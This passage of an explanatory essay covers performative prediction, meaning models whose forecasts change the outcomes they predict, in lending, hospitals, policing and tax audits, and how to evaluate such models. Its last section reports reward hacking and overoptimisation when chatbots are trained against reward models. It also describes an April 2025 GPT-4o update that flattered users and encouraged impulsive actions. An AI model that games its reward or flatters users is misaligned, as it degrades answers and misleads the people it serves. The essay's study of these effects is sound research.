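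The stable model is calibrated, meaning that its forecasts match the rates at which people repay. The optimum has a lower loss even though its forecasts are off by more than six percentage points. Squared loss is the sum of forecast error and the unpredictability of the outcome. At the optimum, forecast error is higher (0.0044 rather than 0), but unpredictability falls by more, from 0.1875 to 0.1789. The optimum's more extreme forecasts make borrowers with good records repay more often and those with poor records repay less often (23% rather than 25%), so outcomes are more certain and easier to predict. In their later review, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this mechanism steering and distinguish it from learning.

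A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts less likely. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If μ stays at 0.2 and ε is −0.2, a lower forecast improves a student's chances. For the weaker half of students, the stable model forecasts a 33.3% chance of graduating, and 33.3% graduate. The optimum forecasts 35.7%, and 32.9% graduate. By overstating these students' chances, it gets them less help and keeps their failure more predictable. A school that minimised performative risk would therefore make its own programme slightly less effective.

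### Why refitting can converge

Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a single stable model, wherever it starts, if

ε × β ÷ γ < 1.

The first quantity, ε, limits how far the records move on average when the model's parameters change by one unit, measured along the shortest routes that turn one dataset into the other. The second, β, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a record or a parameter moves by one unit. The third, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss. If γ is large, the loss rises steeply on every side of its minimum, and one model is clearly the best for any given dataset.

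To see why the condition works, suppose two models are a distance d apart. Their datasets differ by at most ε × d, so the slopes of the loss on those datasets differ by at most β × ε × d. In a bowl with curvature γ, that change in slope moves the lowest point by at most β × ε × d ÷ γ. Each refit therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ε × β ÷ γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated refitting brings the models together wherever they start.

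In the coin example the factor is 0.2, and the distance to the stable model falls from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002. Ten refits reduce the distance about a thousandfold when the factor is 0.5, but the same reduction takes 66 refits when it is 0.9, or 66 years for a bank that refits once a year. Because real datasets are finite, the refits eventually move around in a small region near the stable model instead of reaching it exactly.

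The theorem does not cover most neural networks, because their loss is not bowl-shaped in the weights. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, Mofakhami and colleagues have proved convergence under conditions on a model's predictions instead of its weights. These conditions are also more realistic, because people usually see only a model's predictions.

### Refits that never settle

If any of the conditions fails, refitting may never converge. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* notes that refitting can fail to converge even when the factor is exactly 1.

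If the loss has no curvature, even a weak response to the model can keep retraining from settling. Let θ lie between −1 and 1, let every record have the value 0.1 × θ, and let the loss be the record's value times the θ being fitted. If the institution starts at θ = 1, the records are at 0.1 and the best fit is θ = −1. The records then move to −0.1, and the best fit is θ = 1 again. The refits alternate forever, although θ = 0 is stable. Adding a ridge penalty of 0.1 × θ² to the loss gives it curvature, and the refits become 1, −0.5, 0.25 and so on toward 0. Ridge penalties, which Hennessy and Goodhart justified by the cost of manipulation, can also help retraining settle.

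In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, no stable model exists. The example can be read as a forecast of the chance of a jam on a short cut. If the forecast is 50% or more, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. If the forecast is lower, they all take it and it jams. A forecast of 0% therefore produces a jam, and the next refit gives 100%. Drivers then stay away, and the refit after that gives 0% again. Every forecast in this sequence has a squared loss of 1, the maximum. The performative optimum is a forecast of 50%, the lowest that keeps drivers away. The road then never jams, so the loss is 0.25.

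The jump at 50% causes the trouble, because a tiny change in the forecast there changes everybody's behaviour. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such jumps are common in practice, because decision-makers often compare a prediction with a cutoff. The loan cutoff that kept cycling when one applicant in a hundred ignored the rule is an example.

### A simulated lender

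Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender that refits a credit score. The lender used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with a ridge penalty. The simulation used the records of 18,357 real borrowers, 45% of whom had defaulted, and let them change three of the ten features: the share of available credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans. Each person moved each of these features by ε times its weight in the model, in whichever direction lowered their predicted risk. These changes did not affect anyone's actual chance of default.

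Refitting converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when it was large. But the theorem guaranteed convergence for only one of the values tested, 0.01. Because γ was about 0.054 and β was at least 2, the guarantee required ε to be below about 0.027. The features had a standard deviation of 1, so under that limit a weight of 1 could move a feature by less than 3% of a standard deviation. A variant that took one small step toward the best fit each round also converged for small values of ε, although none of them met that method's condition.

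Retraining may still work when the condition fails, because the limit is exact only for the worst problem with the same three constants. But the simulation was an easy case in one respect, because everyone moved by the same amount. It left out the differences in gaming ability that make a signal less informative in Frankel and Kartik's model.

### Looking for the optimum directly

If the data respond only weakly, the stable model and the optimum must be close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2 × ε × k ÷ γ, where k is the most the loss can change when a record moves by one unit. This limit can be too loose to be useful. In the coin example, θ must lie between 0 and 0.5 to keep forecasts for good records between 50% and 100%. The limit on the distance is 0.4, but the actual distance is 0.083.

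*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that a stable model can even be the worst one available. Suppose every record has the value z = 0.75 × θ, and the loss is ½θ² − θz. Each refit multiplies θ by 0.75, so retraining converges to 0. But a model's loss on the data it produces is −0.25 × θ², which is highest at 0, so every other model does better. In this family of examples, the stable model is the worst one when ε is more than half the limit below which retraining converges.

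In another of their examples, every model is stable. Suppose a manager forecasts how long each job will take, and workers on average take exactly that long, with a random spread proportional to the forecast. Forecasts of ten and twenty minutes per job would then both be correct on average, and refitting would change neither, but the ten-minute forecast would have a quarter of the squared error.

Miller and colleagues therefore propose that the institution first deploy a range of randomly chosen models, record the data each one produces, and estimate how the data depend on the model. It then calculates the performative risk of every candidate and picks the model with the lowest. Two models are enough in the coin example. With θ = 0, 70% of good borrowers repay, and with θ = 0.5, 80% do. The repayment rate rises by 0.1 when θ rises by 0.5, so ε = 0.2, and the formula gives an optimum of 0.333.

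Estimating ε needs far less data than trying out models and keeping the best. With 1,000 borrowers under each of the two models, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.04. To show directly that the optimum has a lower loss than the stable model, the lender would need about 29,000 borrowers under each, enough to make the difference in loss twice its standard error.

The method depends on having the right form for the response. Miller and colleagues analyse it for data that shift in proportion to the model's parameters, as in the credit simulation. More generally, they show that the performative risk is bowl-shaped if two conditions hold. First, ε must be at most half the limit for retraining. Second, if two models' parameters are combined in a weighted average, any fixed model must do no worse on the data the averaged model produces than on the two models' data mixed in the same proportions.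 A search that always moves downhill then finds the optimum.

They tested the method on the same simulated lender. With a very strong response (ε = 100), it was almost as accurate as with a negligible one, while two forms of gradual retraining stopped improving after about 10,000 records. The method also outperformed retraining at ε = 0.0001, and they took this as evidence that stable models do much worse even when the response is weak. That interpretation is doubtful, because at ε = 0.0001 people barely change their data, so the stable model and the optimum should be almost identical. The gap is more probably due to the retraining algorithms learning slowly.

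### Slow responses and scarce deployments

Every round of retraining requires a deployment, and so does every model in the first stage of Miller and colleagues' method. Traffic adjusts to new route advice within hours, but Kehrenberg and colleagues note that loan applicants may need years to learn how to respond to a lender's model. The lender must then wait to see who defaults. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider repeated retraining practical only when samples are easy to obtain, as in a simulation, and know of no solution for an institution that depends on real people who respond slowly.

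When people respond slowly, a model can also look stable before it is. Suppose that in the coin example only a tenth of borrowers adjust to the current model each year, while the rest behave as they did before. Successive refits then give 0.2, 0.204 and 0.208 instead of 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248. The model changes by less than half a percentage point a year, although it is still more than four points from its stable value. Halving that gap takes about eight years.

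Kehrenberg and colleagues also know of no real-world dataset that records how a population responds to many different models. Most experiments add an invented response to real records, as the credit simulation did. The phone experiment in Kenya comes closer, but it was short and its rewards were small. Researchers have therefore largely not tested whether retraining converges in real institutions.

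### How much data a stable model needs

A lender may also want to know how far a forecast could be from the truth. Conformal prediction produces a set of possible outcomes for each person, large enough to contain the true outcome at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It sizes the sets using a model's errors on held-out records, so the 90% holds only if future cases resemble those records. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) ask when the method can still work after retraining reaches a stable model.

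They measure the response by L, the largest change in the probability of any event when the model changes by one unit. L reflects how many records change, while ε also reflects how far they move. Suppose all borrowers report their income in whole thousands. If each then adds just one dollar, the probability that a reported income is a whole thousand falls from 1 to 0. In the coin example, L and ε are both 0.2.

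If L is below 1, the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 − L)², so it is 4 times as much at L = 0.5 as at L = 0, and 100 times as much at L = 0.9. This is because errors in the data are magnified in the stable model. The coin's stable value is μ ÷ (1 − ε), so if ε were 0.9, an error of one percentage point in μ would become an error of ten points in the stable model. Reducing an error tenfold takes 100 times as much data.

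If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee 90% coverage in every such population while also ruling out some outcomes. The proof compares two populations, one whose true repayment rate is always slightly above the forecast and one whose rate is always slightly below it. Refitting pushes the forecast up to nearly 100% in the first and down to nearly 0 in the second. For any sample size, the two can be so alike that the lender can't tell them apart, yet the correct set is "repays" in the first and "defaults" in the second. This is a worst case, and a lender with L above 1 may face a much more predictable population.

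Mahrous and Di Pietro also ran a test on credit data from the same source that Perdomo and colleagues used. When they set the ranges from old data, coverage fell well below 90% as manipulation grew stronger. Retraining first and then using fresh data kept coverage close to 90%, but the ranges were much wider. They advise institutions to estimate L in pilot deployments. If L is 1 or more, they recommend weakening the influence of predictions on decisions instead of collecting more data. Their guarantee holds on average over the whole population, so coverage could still be poor in a particular group.

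### When the refits stop changing

Once people have had time to respond and refitting no longer changes the model, no other model of the same type would do better on the data now arriving. Refitting again is pointless until something else changes.

The designer still doesn't know how much the model has shaped those data. In the coin example, the lender forecasts 75% for good records and sees 75% repay. This fits μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, but it also fits μ = 0.25 and ε = 0, where the forecast has no effect, and μ = 0.05 and ε = 0.8. In the last case, the repayment rates of borrowers with good and poor records would differ by only ten percentage points if the lender forecast 50% for everybody, so the interest rates would be causing most of the difference the lender observes. More data from the same model can't distinguish these cases, since every borrower with a good record gets the same forecast.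 The earlier rounds can help, because repayment rose from 70% to 74% as θ went from 0 to 0.2, but only if nothing else changed in those years. Giving a random group of borrowers a different forecast is a safer test.

Retraining might also have settled on a different model. When the population responds strongly to the classifier, there can be several stable models, like the two self-confirming beliefs in Coate and Loury's example, and the one the institution reaches depends on where retraining starts.

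Changing the objective may not help either. A lender that wants fewer defaults might add a penalty for the default rate to its loss function. But in each refit, last year's data already fix the default rate, so the penalty is the same for every candidate model and doesn't change which one the lender chooses. Miller and colleagues show that this holds for any penalty that depends only on the data. Similarly, a tax authority that only refits would gain nothing by replacing accuracy with Penn and Patty's precision objective at a standard of ½.

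A designer who anticipates the response can avoid the performative optimum's exaggerated forecasts by minimizing performative risk among calibrated models only. In the coin example, only two models are calibrated. The model with θ = 0 forecasts 50% for everybody and has a loss of 0.25, while the stable model has a loss of 0.1875, so the designer would end up back at the stable model.

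## Judging a classifier in use

When a lender's model stops changing from one refit to the next, the lender still doesn't know whether the model has made borrowers better off. To find out, it has to compare outcomes with and without the model. Accuracy after deployment is a poor substitute, since when an institution acts on its predictions, accuracy can fall because outcomes have improved or rise because they have got worse.

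### The same warning in two hospitals

Suppose a model flags 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients as likely to do badly. Under existing care, doctors treat a third of patients like these. 20% of the treated patients and 80% of the untreated ones do badly, for a total of 60 out of the 100. Of the 900 patients the model doesn't flag, 90 do badly. Precision here means the share of flagged patients who do badly.

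One hospital uses the warning to decide who needs treatment, and treats all 100 patients. A second hospital is short of beds and uses the same warning to decide which patients treatment is unlikely to save, so it treats none of them.

| | Existing care | Warning prompts treatment | Hospital withholds treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who do badly | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Precision | 60% | 20% | 80% |
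| Accuracy, all 1,000 patients | 87% | 83% | 89% |
| All patients who do badly | 150 | 110 | 170 |

The two hospitals use identical models. The model scores higher on both accuracy and precision in the second hospital, even though 60 more patients do badly there than in the first.

The prediction is self-defeating in the first hospital, because acting on it prevents the predicted outcome, and self-fulfilling in the second. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, a 2024 article, distinguishes two kinds of self-fulfilling prediction. A "transformative" one changes the outcome, as it does for the 20 patients who would have done well under existing care. An "operative" one changes only how the outcome comes about, as when a patient who would have died anyway dies after doctors withdraw treatment. The hospital's records look the same in both cases, so doctors can't tell from them which patients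 they could have saved.

### When better discrimination means harm

Medical researchers often judge a model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who doesn't, with ties counting as half. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. To reduce overtreatment, the centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who tend to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

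Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. Of the slow-growing group, 70% survive six months with or without treatment. Of the fast-growing group, 50% survive six months with treatment and 30% without. The new policy lowers overall survival from 60% to 50%, while the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUC signals harm. They assume the model uses one yes-or-no feature, doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Under these assumptions, treatment changes for only one of the two groups defined by that feature, so a higher AUC means this group's outcomes have moved further from the other's.

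| Who gets treatment under the model | Previous policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor outlook | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor outlook | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The table applies narrowly, because few hospitals treat everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer it only as a way to look for harm after a hospital has deployed a model without a proper evaluation. But it does show why a falling AUC can be ambiguous. In 2017, the US health-software company Epic released a tool for predicting sepsis and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. A 2021 study found 0.63. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites the drop as a failure of prediction, but van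 Amsterdam and colleagues point out that AUC can also fall because doctors respond to the warnings and save patients.

Calibration is no more reliable. If a model is calibrated both before and after deployment and the mix of patients hasn't changed, the expected number of bad outcomes hasn't changed either, because it equals the sum of the forecasts in both periods. Such a model can still be useful. A hospital might use it to stop giving a treatment that doesn't work, which would leave survival the same and spare patients the side effects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

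### Estimating the effect before deployment

In *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024), Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij define the *deployment effect* as the average outcome with the system minus the average outcome without it. They prove that data on features and outcomes from only one of these situations are not enough to determine the effect without further assumptions. A hospital, for example, also needs data from the other situation on whatever the system affects patients through, which is usually the doctor's decision.

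Before deployment, the hospital can show the warning to one doctor, who records what they would do, while a second doctor treats the patient without seeing it. Suppose the doctors who see the warning would treat 75 of the 100 flagged patients. From the outcomes under existing care, the hospital expects 75 × 20% + 25 × 80% = 35 of them to do badly instead of 60. The estimated deployment effect is 25 fewer bad outcomes, and the hospital can make this estimate before changing anyone's treatment. Once the system is in use, doctors can record their intended treatment before they see the prediction, so the hospital can estimate what would have happened without it.

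The estimate depends on several conditions:

- The prediction affects patients only through the recorded decision.
- Treated and untreated patients with the same recorded features are otherwise comparable. If doctors also consider frailty, for example, the hospital has to record frailty.
- Existing data include patients of every kind whom doctors would treat under the new system, and of every kind whom they would leave untreated.

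Comparability is probably the hardest condition to meet. If doctors already treat the third of patients who benefit most, the rest will do worse than the 20% figure suggests, and 35 is too optimistic. The method also takes a second doctor's time for each case, and doctors may not do what they said they would.

Boeken and colleagues also show how retraining can undo a successful deployment. After the first hospital treats all its flagged patients, only 20% of them do badly, so a model refitted to its data would stop flagging such patients. Doctors would go back to treating a third of them, and 60% would do badly again. In Boeken and colleagues' simulation, such retraining cancelled the entire improvement. They recommend that an alarm predict the risk a person would face without the system, here 60%. A stable model instead predicts the risk with the system in use.

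Accurately predicting people's risk under existing care doesn't show who would benefit from help. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly flags a student as likely to drop out, but the student is planning to move to another city. Tutoring would do more for a student with failing grades. To choose between them, a school needs to predict each student's outcome with and without tutoring, which requires a trial or records of everything that affected both who got tutoring and how students did.

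### Outcomes for people who are refused

When a lender refuses an applicant, it doesn't learn whether they would have repaid. Suppose it approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 540 of them repay. If none of the 400 it refused would have repaid, its accuracy is 94%. If all of them would have, its accuracy is 54%. The lender can report that 90% of its approved borrowers repay, but it can't tell where its accuracy falls between 54% and 94%.

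Outcome data often cover only the people who were accepted. Wang and colleagues note that Upstart, which uses machine learning to assess borrowers, has default data only on people who received loans, and that HireVue trains its hiring models on people whom employers hired. Refitting a model on such data can show which approvals were mistakes, but not which refusals were.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a medical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A hospital might refuse ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, who could include stem-cell transplant recipients. If the technology then improves enough to save these patients, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receive it.

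*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking at patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. This helps only partly, because doctors probably saw some reason for hope in the patients they chose, so those patients' results will look better than those of a typical refused patient.

Random exceptions avoid this bias. If the lender approves 100 of the 400 refused applicants at random and 60 repay, it can estimate that 240 of the 400 would have repaid and that its accuracy is 70%, with a standard error of about two percentage points. The exceptions cost the lender what it loses on the 40 defaults, minus the interest from the 60 who repay. It can reduce this cost by choosing more of its exceptions near the cutoff, as long as every refused applicant has a known chance of selection and it weights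 the results accordingly. Random exceptions do much more harm with a scarce machine such as ECMO, because an exception for one patient may mean that another goes without.

### Police records and patrols

Police data have a related gap, because officers discover crime mainly where they patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn that holds one ball for each recorded incident, coloured by area. Each day, a ball drawn at random determines which of two areas an officer visits. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

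If the areas have equal crime rates, the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting records and on chance. With 90 records in one area and 10 in the other, the split will probably stay close to 90 to 10 forever, and the department never learns that the areas are alike.

If an officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to another, the urn model eventually sends all patrols to the second area. But starting from 100 records in each area, it would need trillions of records before 90% of patrols went there. When crime rates are similar, the more realistic danger is that an old imbalance persists.

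The runaway is faster when the rates differ more and the system discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in two areas of Oakland, California, where estimated drug use implied that 56.7% of patrols should go to the first. Each record had a 1% chance of being dropped every day, and within 1,000 days nearly all patrols went to the first area. Adding residents' own crime reports, with equal weight, lowers the first area's share to about 60%, according to their equation. But this assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both areas.

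A department that checked its predictions against its own records would miss the problem, since most new incidents would come from the area where it had predicted them. Ensign and colleagues correct the data by keeping only some of the incidents that officers discover. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the department keeps 10% of the incidents officers discover there and 90% of those they discover in the other area. In the simulations, the patrol shares then settled around the correct values. The correction works only if officers on patrol discover crime in proportion to its true rate. It cannot remove bias in whom they stop or what they record.

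### Forecasts that are right and still unhelpful

An institution might hope to avoid these problems by making forecasts that remain correct after people respond to them. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this was generally impossible, because people's responses to a public forecast can make it wrong. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that such forecasts can exist. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows how to find them efficiently, even if people's behaviour changes abruptly when the forecast crosses some threshold.

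The method adjusts its forecasts after each outcome so that past errors cancel out, both overall and within many chosen groups. For each new person, it then randomly picks one of the forecasting rules it used earlier. The result holds when forecasts affect outcomes but not features, so it doesn't cover gaming.

Randomness is necessary because sometimes no single forecast can be right. In Perdomo's example, the outcome is one percentage point more likely than forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if it is higher. A forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and a figure just above it is correct on average, with a squared loss of about 0.25. But a forecast of 0% makes the outcome occur 1% of the time, for a loss of 0.01. A forecast of 100% has the same loss, since the outcome then occurs 99% of the time.

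These last two forecasts are equally accurate, although one almost eliminates the outcome and the other makes it nearly universal. If the outcome is default on a loan, that difference matters far more than the prediction loss. The earlier traffic example, where a forecast of 50% kept the road clear, has the same problem. Alternating at random between 50% and a figure just below it is calibrated on average and has almost the same squared loss as always forecasting 50%, but the road jams half the time.

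*Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* makes a similar objection to methods that account for people's responses when optimizing for accuracy, and concludes that these methods often lead to undesirable results.

### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues argue that institutions should presume that many of these systems are illegitimate. They define *predictive optimisation* as using machine learning to predict someone's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. This includes credit and bail scores, but not tax scores used to detect existing dishonesty or systems used only to choose where to send patrols.

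"Against Predictive Optimization" reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and checked eight consequential ones for seven flaws. Five of the flaws have come up already: wrong labels, unrepresentative data, unequal errors between groups, gaming, and the gap between a good prediction and a good decision. The sixth is that social outcomes are hard to predict. A linear model with two features did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. The seventh is that people need a way to contest decisions, and providing one uses up the staff time that automation was supposed to save. In the Netherlands, a welfare-fraud system wrongly accused 30,000 parents, and the scandal brought down the government.

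Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system. They conclude that developers should have to show how a new system avoids the flaws, instead of leaving civil society to prove harm each time.

Many of the flaws in classifiers also affect the alternatives. A judge who makes mistakes faces the same conflict between fairness criteria as an algorithm, and people game handwritten rules too. In a defence of prediction that Wang and colleagues discuss, Johnson and Zhang argue that bureaucratic rules are crude, rarely tested and open to lobbying. Wang and colleagues reply that institutions could test their rules, and that simple formulas are often about as accurate as machine learning, though the second point counts more against complicated models than against prediction.

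In another defence, Kleinberg and co-authors argue that some decisions need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain, because carrying it doesn't affect the weather. They apply this to hip and knee replacements, which do little for patients who die soon afterwards. They estimate that giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to other patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations and redirect $158 million a year. Wang and colleagues object that this would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, nearly four for each futile operation avoided, and that the model doesn't account for differences in how much patients benefit. These are serious objections, but they don't show that patients would do worse than under surgeons' current choices.

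The evidence on the eight systems has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues chose prominent systems with enough documentation to criticise. More than half of their 56 findings rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, which they attribute largely to developers' secrecy. The findings show that the flaws are widespread among such systems, but not how large the flaws are or whether each system is worse than what it replaced. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse, and that low-stakes uses such as travel advertising need less justification. To allocate scarce goods, they suggest lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard, or simple categories like those governments used for Covid vaccines.

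The burden of proof these critics set is reasonable for high-stakes decisions that people can't avoid, because the institution controls the data and the rollout needed for a fair comparison. Several of them later joined Perdomo and others in a more constructive proposal. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) treats deploying a system as an intervention, to be evaluated by its effects.

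### Comparing with no deployment

An institution can first run the model silently, computing scores without showing them to anyone. This measures precision under existing care, which was 60% in the hospital example, and catches faults in the data feed. It is cheap, but it delays any benefit and leaves the hospital holding warnings that nobody acts on. It also can't show what doctors would do with the warnings.

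The easiest way to estimate the effect is to compare outcomes before and after launch, but something else may have changed at the same time, such as another policy or the general trend in outcomes.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the best test. The hospital gives the model to randomly chosen doctors and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. Randomising individual patients would be less reliable, because a doctor who sees warnings for some patients may start to treat the others differently. The model should also run for the second group of doctors, without showing them its warnings, so that the hospital can compare flagged patients across the two groups.

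Randomising doctors instead of individual patients requires a larger trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in bad outcomes from 60% to 50%, the hospital would need about 385 flagged patients in each group if it randomised patients individually. If each doctor sees 50 flagged patients and 5% of the variation in outcomes lies between doctors, randomising doctors would require about 1,330 patients, or 27 doctors, in each group. Randomised experiments are possible even in courts. *Reply to the discussants of “Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making”* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) discusses one that tested a pretrial risk score.

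If every unit will eventually get the system, the institution can randomise the start dates. Comparing units that have started with units still waiting, in the same month, removes the effect of general trends. People may accept this more readily than a permanent control group, but the comparison ends when the last unit starts, which may be before loans default or people learn to game the score.

The results should include more than accuracy. Suppose the tax authority uses its score in some randomly chosen districts and penalises nobody in the others. It then audits 1,000 random returns from each group, with these results:

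| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest taxpayers | 700 | 800 |
| Honest taxpayers penalised | 0 | 127 |
| Dishonest taxpayers left alone | 300 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 77.3% |

If the honest share had stayed at 70%, accuracy with the score would have been 73.9%. Sorting taxpayers accounts for 3.9 points of the 7.3-point gain, and changed behaviour accounts for the other 3.4. But for every 100 additional honest taxpayers, the authority penalises 127 honest ones, who together lose $1.27 million at stakes of $10,000 each. The authority should report these figures for each affected group, along with what honest people spend to make their returns look honest.

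The comparison requires 2,000 audits. Even then, the estimated difference in honesty between the two sets of districts has a standard error of about two percentage points, and more if districts differ for other reasons.

Unless the authority keeps a few randomly chosen districts out of the rollout, it will have no current estimate of how people behave without the score. Leaving districts out treats similar taxpayers differently and gives up some of the benefit. At the measured effect, leaving out 5% of districts would mean about five fewer honest taxpayers per 1,000 nationwide.

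## When the outputs of an AI system in training are what is classified

Developers train chatbots partly on scores from a *reward model*, a second model that rates the chatbot's answers. Training shifts the answers toward whatever scores well, so Goodhart's law applies even though the population that responds isn't made up of people. A tax authority can't rerun a year with a different cutoff to see how the same taxpayers would have behaved, but a developer can come close to doing this with an AI system.

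### How a reward model sorts answers

To build a reward model, a developer shows people two answers to the same question and records which one they prefer. The developer then fits a model that gives each answer a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

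When a reward model scores one output a point higher than another, the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring output is 73%. With a two-point lead, it is 88%. The reward model therefore classifies pairs of outputs, and its accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that it ranks as people did.

The developer can use the scores in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the system writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, much as the tax authority exempted the businesses with the top 1% of scores. In reinforcement learning, the developer repeatedly adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely.

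The target is how good an answer is, and the signal is its score. The recorded preferences are a proxy label, because people sometimes prefer an answer that only looks good. The population is all the answers the system might give. Training can improve these answers, or it can raise their scores without improving them, which researchers call reward hacking. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which more training raises the score but lowers the quality.

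### The first systematic measurement

Tracking quality throughout training takes more human ratings than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised answers against the proxies, and tracked the gold model's scores for those answers.

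They measured how far the answers had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1) ÷ n. With the gold score starting at 0, these curves fitted the results:

- best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25 can illustrate what the best-of-n curve implies.

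| Answers per question (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The proxy score rises all the way down such a table, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted their results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance.

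Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data but stop being better past some length greater than any in that data. Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, because with such noise the average value of the goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter.

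The reference in this experiment was a model with the same basic architecture as the proxies, so the experiment measured how one model's scores diverged from another's. It did not measure any difference between the answers people choose and the answers that serve them well, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

### Does the pattern hold up?

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with a newer method, in which a language model marks answers against a written list of criteria. They trained an 8-billion-parameter system on medical questions with a weaker model as judge, and had a stronger model from another developer mark test answers every 20 training steps. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the weaker judge climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by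 about 22 points from its peak. Ignoring a random half of the criteria at each step reduced that fall to about 16 points.

The stronger judge is also a model, so it may be biased too. Yang and colleagues reply, correctly, that a constant bias could not make its curve fall while the other rises, but a judge's bias may change as the answers do. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a small study of legal reasoning, avoids the problem by using questions with known answers. It reports that accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points over training. The system went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers became longer and gained citations and legal jargon. Accuracy on a smaller test had already fallen from 50% to 33% by step 45 of 476, so there was little sign of the initial improvement that Gao and colleagues saw.

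An imperfect reward model can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes one that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers perfectly, so best-of-n picks the best of them. The same paper cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

The gold-model experiments leave out human error, which was involved in a case from a commercial product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its reward signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Before the release, automated evaluations had generally looked good and users in a small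 trial seemed to like the model, though some expert testers felt something was off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It believes several changes combined to cause the problem, so the ratings may be only part of the explanation.

### What the developer controls

The probability that an AI system would give an answer before training, and how hard the developer optimises, limit how far training can shift the system's answers. There is no equivalent of the effort or expense that people face in changing their signals, which the designer has to discover. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(h × score), where h is the strength of optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

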